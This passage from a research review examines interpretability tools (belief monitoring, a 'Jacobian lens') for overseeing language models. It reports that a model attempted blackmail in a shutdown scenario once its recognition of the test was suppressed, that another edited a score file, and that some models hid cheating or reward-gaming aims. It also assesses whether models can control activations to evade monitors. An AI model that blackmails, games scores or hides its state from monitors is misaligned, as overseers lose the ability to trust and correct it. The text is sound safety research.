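They first tested whether these beliefs affect answers. Inserting a state that encoded the answer the model had not chosen changed its final answer in 28% of cases, compared with 6.5% for an unrelated state. When they forced the model to reproduce its original reasoning word for word, so that only its hidden states differed, 19% of answers still changed. The beliefs therefore affect answers, and not only through the written reasoning, but these results don't show that anything monitors the beliefs.

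To test monitoring, researchers showed a model 30 questions, each labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant one of its beliefs had been. Without explaining the labels, they asked the model to label new questions. The model only had to report its state, not control it. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B gave the right label 42 to 54% of the time, where chance is 33%. On cases where the two models' beliefs differed, each model predicted its own labels better than the other's.

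The causal test inserted a "New York" state without changing the question. Gemma then labelled that belief "high" on 47% of questions, up from 17%. Across both models, the insertion moved the labels by an average of 0.52 in the expected direction, compared with 0.09 for an unrelated belief. The reports therefore depend on the models' internal state and not just on the wording of the question.

The researchers point out that this result doesn't require a separate monitoring process. The insertion puts more "New York" into the residual stream, and ordinary later computation could turn that content into a higher label. They also chose the inserted states with the same measure that defines the labels, so the test isn't fully independent. The result meets the loose definition of monitoring, but the strict definition remains untested.

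A further experiment asked whether a model responds to conflict between its beliefs. If φ₁ and φ₂ are the shares of layers at one position that encode each belief, then

conflict = φ₁ × φ₂ × (1 − |φ₁ − φ₂|).

Two beliefs at 0.6 each give a conflict score of 0.36, while beliefs at 0.9 and 0.3 give about 0.11. When conflict was higher, Llama more closely followed instructions about whom to trust. When told to trust the user, it accepted the user's false claim in 39% of low-conflict cases and 53% of high-conflict ones. When told to trust its own knowledge, it accepted the claim in 11% of low-conflict cases and 7% of high-conflict ones.

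The researchers then raised the conflict directly in cases where the model had answered correctly, by inserting both beliefs without changing the written reasoning. The answer changed in 10.3% of cases when the instruction was to trust the user and in 1.4% when it was to trust the model's own knowledge. They argue that the same intervention can't produce this difference unless the model uses the conflict signal. But a model told to trust the user may already be closer to answering "New York", so a small intervention would change its answer more easily. Comparing cases in which the model preferred "Paris" by the same margin under both instructions would help decide between these explanations.

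### Which checks depend on internal state?

The Countdown heads and the consistency heads check written output, since they compare numbers in the text. The signal after a trivia answer also checks written output, but it involves more than rereading because it draws on knowledge that the text doesn't contain. The restarts under steering are also a response to written output, because off-topic text is enough to produce them.

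The best evidence that models are sensitive to their internal state is that belief labels changed while the question stayed the same, and that models detected injected concepts. The conflict experiment and the continued recovery under steering might also be evidence, but both have simpler explanations that nobody has ruled out yet.

In all of these cases, an experimenter had put something into the model's activations. It is unclear whether a model can detect an ordinary error in its own computation without relying on the text the error produces. One could test this by disrupting the model's arithmetic during a Countdown attempt, forcing it to write the correct number anyway, and checking whether it still marks the attempt as wrong.

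## What oversight could use and deception could exploit

People who oversee a language model would like a handle on it, meaning a part or direction they can read to learn what the model is about to do, or change to stop the model from doing it. A useful handle would meet four conditions.

- It reads the state that matters. A signal for alarming vocabulary says little about whether a model is planning harm.
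- The model's behaviour changes when someone changes the handle. Otherwise, people can watch it but can't use it to intervene.
- Few other routes lead to the same behaviour.
- It survives further training, because developers keep training their models.

Refusal in OLMo-3 falls short on the first condition, since it uses so little of what the model knows about harm.

Similar structures could also help a deceptive model. A model that can tell when someone is testing it could behave well only then, and a model that can control its own activations could hide its deception from anyone who reads them.

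### The Jacobian lens

The most promising new method that oversight might use comes from Anthropic. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to read from a model's activations the words it is disposed to output, even if it never outputs them.

An older method, the logit lens, multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by the output matrix, as if the model had stopped there. It works poorly at early layers because the later layers would still have transformed the vector a great deal. The Jacobian lens first estimates what those later layers do on average. Let *h*(ℓ, *t*) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position *t*, and let *h*(final, *t*′) be the final vector at the same position or a later one. The researchers calculate

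*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)

over many positions in 1,000 texts. The derivative is a matrix, called the Jacobian, that gives the change in each entry of the final vector for a small change in each entry of the earlier one. The lens is then

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*(ℓ) *h*)),

where *W* is the output matrix and norm is the model's usual final rescaling. This produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the researchers read the words at the top of the list.

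The averaging matters because a direction can promote a word in one text and have no effect on it in others. Suppose one direction raises the logit of "fake" by 5 in only one of 1,000 texts, and another raises it by 0.5 in all of them. The average increases are 0.005 and 0.5, so the lens links "fake" mainly to the second direction.

At each layer, the lens gives every token its own direction, but only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at a time. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a sum of a few such directions can express. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations at any layer.

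This small part has a large effect on what the model reports. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" was high on the list just before the answer. When they swapped the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". They also split vectors for whole concepts into a component inside the J-space, which held 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. With both scaled to the same size, swapping the J-space component put the new word among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The remainder's effect fell to zero when they also kept it from altering the J-space at later layers.

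The J-space also affects reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an example in which the model is asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in the lens partway through the network, and replacing it with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

However, much of what the model does doesn't depend on the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage, it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. When they removed the most active J-space contents throughout a text, multi-step reasoning almost disappeared, but the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions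 about as well as before. The J-space is therefore more useful for monitoring or controlling deliberate reasoning than well-practised behaviour.

A few attention heads help carry J-space contents from one token position to another. Gurnee and colleagues used the weights to pick the 1% of heads in the relevant layers that copied J-space directions most strongly and faithfully. When they set these heads' outputs to zero, the model reported an injected concept 9% of the time, down from 54%. Removing random heads from the same layers did not lower the rate. Removing the selected heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. The selected heads seem fairly specialised, but the researchers did not test them as a safety control.

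### Unspoken words in safety tests

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Before Sonnet 4.5 wrote anything, the lens listed "leverage" and "blackmail" at the emails about the affair, and "survival" at the news of the shutdown. It also listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as staged.

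To find out whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues selected 28 words and word fragments such as "fictional", "simulation" and "testing". They removed the corresponding directions from the J-space layers and ran six versions of the test 30 times each.

| Behaviour of Sonnet 4.5 | Unedited | Test-related directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| States in its reasoning that the situation is a test | 71% | 3% |
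| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

Recognising the test was therefore one reason the model avoided blackmail. There were other reasons, because the edited model still declined in 167 runs, usually on ethical grounds.

As well as hiding the test, the edit may have made the model less suspicious in general, since directions for "fake", "sham" and "fals" could support suspicion of many kinds. A less suspicious model might reason worse about many things. Removing 28 unrelated directions instead would help show how much of the blackmail came from losing these particular ones. The 7% rate doesn't estimate how often the model would attempt blackmail in real use, but the method lets evaluators find misbehaviour that an ordinary test would have missed.

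In other audits, the lens gave information about misconduct that was already visible in the model's actions. Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the score file, which an auditor could have seen in the transcript. As the model typed the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". This is evidence that the model represented the edit as manipulation, which makes an innocent mistake less likely.

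A harder test is whether the lens can reveal a bad disposition when the model's output looks normal. Gurnee and colleagues ran this test on a model that other researchers had trained to misbehave. Those researchers fine-tuned it on invented documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat. Later safety training improved its behaviour in conversation but not in longer coding tasks it carried out as an agent.

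Gurnee and colleagues gave the model 40 ordinary coding requests, made each reply begin with "I", and read the lens at that word. On a request for a program to check credit card numbers, the lens's list of words included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". For a comparison model without this training, the list included words such as "code" and "request" instead. In this case, further safety training weakened the signal without removing it, and some of the misbehaviour also remained.

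It is less clear that the words reveal an intention, because they were already prominent after the model had read the documents, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. The model may have learned from the documents to associate coding with words about cheating, and the lens could be detecting that association rather than a plan to cheat.

A second model had learned to tailor its answers to the supposed biases of the automated scorers used in its training, and to hide this aim from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared in a comparison model, and the logit lens found neither in the trained one. The researchers knew what to look for, but an auditor who didn't know the hidden aim would have had to notice these two words in a list that also contained "assistant", "chat" and "bot".

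### Recognition of tests in newer models

Before releasing a model, developers now check whether it recognises tests without saying so, and they report the results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's testing. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on inhibiting the internal representations of this recognition. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 could apparently distinguish most evaluations from real use in its internal representations, but that this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless actions for a user even when its activations indicate awareness that the actions are transgressive.

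For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts from its behavioural audit. A judge then scored how far each model's internal recognition of a test was connected to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares the shares of transcripts that met this standard:

| Model | Transcripts connecting recognition of a test to a choice |
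|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this recognition changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is a good one, because a judge can see a plausible connection in a readout without anyone having tested it. To measure the effect, researchers would have to change the recognition and compare the model's behaviour, as Gurnee and colleagues did with Sonnet 4.5.

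A model's behaviour may also depend less on whether it recognises a test than on what it thinks the test is for. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. The models had to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the evaluations, the opposite of what we would expect from models that behave well only when tested. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the right objective or a wrong one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

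A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 seems to conflict with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a coding prompt that tempted the model to cheat and added a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while the rate for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

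But the added line mentions behaviour, so it also hints at the objective. Fable 5.2 may have responded to that hint instead of to being told it was in a test, which would fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding. Adding a line that mentions a benchmark but not what it measures would help to separate the two effects. The same question applies to the edit of Sonnet 4.5, since the 28 directions concerned whether the situation was artificial, not what the test was measuring. Monitoring or editing a model's belief that it is in a test could therefore miss its belief about what the test measures, which may matter more.

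### Signs of self-monitoring

Gurnee and colleagues also found unspoken words that seem to be about the model's own replies. When Sonnet 4.5 played one of 40 characters, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked highly at the start of its turn, but they did not when it played its usual role. They never ranked highly in the base model on the same transcripts. Post-training therefore seems to have added a signal that the coming reply departs from the model's normal character.

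In another experiment, the researchers found pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and lower food costs, where the model clearly preferred one. They then forced its reply to begin by choosing the other. "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens right after the forced choice, much more strongly than in the base model, yet the model went on to argue for that choice in 88% of cases. When they forced it to state a factual error or attribute an obviously wrong preference to someone else, it defended the mistake only 3% of the time.

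The "BUT" signal is at most a candidate monitor, because it is unclear whether anything the model does depends on it. An outside observer might still be able to use it as a sign that the text does not match the model's own preference.

In the most suggestive experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model *not* to think about a concept while it copied an unrelated sentence, but the concept usually appeared in the lens anyway. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of these trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. The researchers tentatively interpret these words as a trace of the model appraising its own thinking, but they haven't shown that the words result from the failure to suppress the concept rather than from the instruction. Comparing failed trials with successful ones would help,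 but the model almost never succeeded in this experiment.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache interpret these findings as "preliminary signatures of self-monitoring". Both helped develop global workspace theory, which holds that people are conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They think the J-space resembles such a workspace because many parts of the model can use its contents, whether to answer a question or to reason silently.

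They also describe several differences from the brain. The theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons, but the J-space consists of directions spread over the same neurons that do everything else, so an overseer has no separate set of units to watch. The brain also keeps information active through loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass.

Another difference concerns how information enters the workspace, which in people happens suddenly once a stimulus is strong enough. Dehaene and Naccache propose showing a model images at gradually increasing contrast to test whether the J-space responds at a threshold while earlier layers respond smoothly. Ahmad and colleagues' dose experiments follow the same logic. Later analyses by Gurnee and colleagues partly support a threshold. When the evidence was ambiguous, early layers represented the ambiguity, but the J-space quickly settled on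 one interpretation.

### Training a model on what it would say

If silent reasoning uses the same directions as speech, training a model to say different things should also change how it reasons silently. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They interrupted 10,000 partly completed tasks and asked the model to reflect, for example on the most honest thing it could do. They showed it principles from Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should behave, to guide its answers. They then removed the principles from the training examples and trained the model only on the reflections.

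In the tests that followed, nobody asked the model to reflect. One test cast it as an agent that had made up a software bug, and asked it for a progress report. The other gave it a professional role with hidden instructions to deceive the user. Both tests are scored from 0 to 1, and lower is more honest. The researchers also repeated the tests after removing the directions for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active with training.

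| Test | Version of Haiku 4.5 | Directions intact | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | Before training | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Invented bug | After training | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Instructions to deceive | Before training | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Instructions to deceive | After training | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the first test, removing the directions reversed nearly all the improvement and left the original model unchanged. This is good evidence that the new J-space contents caused the more honest reports.

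The second test is less clear. Removing the directions also made the original model more deceptive, so the fair comparison is between the two models with the same directions removed from both. They then differ by 0.25, compared with 0.33 when the directions are intact. About three quarters of the improvement therefore remained and must have come from other changes.

The method could also make the lens harder to use as a monitor. After this training, words such as "honestly" and "ethical" appear more often in the lens. On the second test, most of the improvement did not depend on these words. An overseer should therefore be cautious about treating them as proof that the model is about to act honestly.

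### What the lens can miss

The lens can only show concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept without a simple name may not appear clearly. The lens's list of words also doesn't show how the concepts relate. For example, "trick" could mean that the model plans to trick the user or that it suspects the user is tricking it. In roughly the first third of the network, most of the words make no sense, and the researchers don't know whether the J-space is absent there or the lens fails to read it.

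The most serious limit for oversight is that a model can perform well-practised behaviour without using the J-space, as seen with the Spanish passage. Gurnee and colleagues warn that this could include misbehaviour that training has reinforced often enough. They recommend the lens as a low-overhead addition to other methods and do not claim that watching the J-space is sufficient. Editing the J-space might not be reliable either, since a model that recovers from steering, as Llama-3.3-70B sometimes did, might also recover from an edit made for safety.

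### Can a model control its own activations?

An activation monitor is a probe that scores a model's activations for something like deception. It is reliable only if the model can't change the score without changing its behavior.

Models can change their activations to some extent when asked. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the lens. When they told a model to ignore a concept, the concept appeared less often than when they told the model to think about it, but more often than when they didn't mention it. But to evade a monitor, a model would have to reduce a signal that its own behaviour produces, perhaps without knowing what the monitor measures.

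In neurofeedback, a technique from neuroscience, a person sees a score calculated from their own brain activity and tries to raise or lower it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted this technique to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. They showed a model up to 256 sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour, each labelled 0 or 1 according to the model's own activations along a chosen direction. They then asked the model for a new sentence that matched one of the labels.

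The models' activations moved in the requested direction, more so with more examples. Control was strongest for a direction that separated moral sentences from immoral ones. It was weaker for directions without a clear meaning, especially those that accounted for little of the variation in activations. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor and control a small part of their internal activity, and warned that this ability could undermine activation monitors.

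Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that the models could have succeeded without any access to their activations. If the sentences labelled 1 are all about kindness, a model can write another kind sentence, and the words will produce the right activations. Ji-An and colleagues also ran a version in which they supplied the final sentence, but Aoki and colleagues argue that the model could still have been planning a kind sentence of its own when it processed the supplied one.

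They therefore removed the examples. The model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and maximise a score without knowing what it measured. In some sessions the score rose as a probe's output rose, in others it fell as the output rose, and in others it was random. Of 120 comparisons across four models, 45 showed a significant difference in the expected direction. All the effects were small, and more than half came from one dataset of film reviews. In the example they plot, the probe's output rose over the session under all three kinds of score, including the random one.

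Aoki and colleagues conclude that these models can't reliably control activations that they have no way to influence through their words. Their results make pattern matching a plausible explanation for the earlier findings but don't show that it was the cause. They also note that a model could fail this test and still have the ability.

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, October 2026) directly tested the pattern-matching explanation. One model wrote sentences, a second model read them, and the score was computed from the second model's activations. If access to its own activations helps a model, it should be able to move its own score further than an equally skilled model writing for it can.

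The experiment paired each of five models with each of 42 scores, most of them designed to be hard to guess from the text. By turn 20, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale, and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. Both moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so they evidently learned from the feedback which sentences moved the scores. The other three models hardly moved their own scores.

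Baldelli and colleagues then fixed the sentence and tested ten models. They compared sessions that showed real scores with sessions that showed random ones, and calculated

control = (real − random, when told to raise the score) − (real − random, when told to lower it).

Subtracting the second difference cancels any effect of real feedback that is the same under both instructions. After 30 turns, the result was 0.4 points for Gemma-4-31B, 1.1 for Qwen3.6-27B and 1.8 for Qwen3.5-27B. The other seven models stayed within 0.2 points of zero. Because the sentence was always the same, the three models' success can't have come from choosing better words. They seem to have some control over how they process a sentence, but its effect is about a tenth as large as that of choosing their own words, and nobody yet knows how it works.

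The researchers also asked eight of the models to raise or lower the scores of six activation monitors, including one for deception, on sentences that the monitors flagged. Only Qwen3.5-27B showed any control, and only when it didn't know what the score measured. Its score rose under both instructions, but rose about one point more when the instruction was to raise it. Averaged over the monitors, no model lowered the score when told to, and letting the models reason first produced no lasting control.

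This is fairly reassuring about models of this kind, but they had at most 32 billion parameters, and more capable models may do better. Baldelli and colleagues also cite work by McGuinness and colleagues in which fine-tuning taught models to evade activation monitors. So a monitor that a model can't evade by trying may still fail after the model is trained further.

For now, the monitors' instability looks like the larger problem. Their scores for a repeated sentence drifted by tens of points over a session, whether the feedback was real or random. An overseer who sets an alarm threshold using short conversations could get false alarms or missed warnings in long ones, even if the model isn't trying to hide anything.
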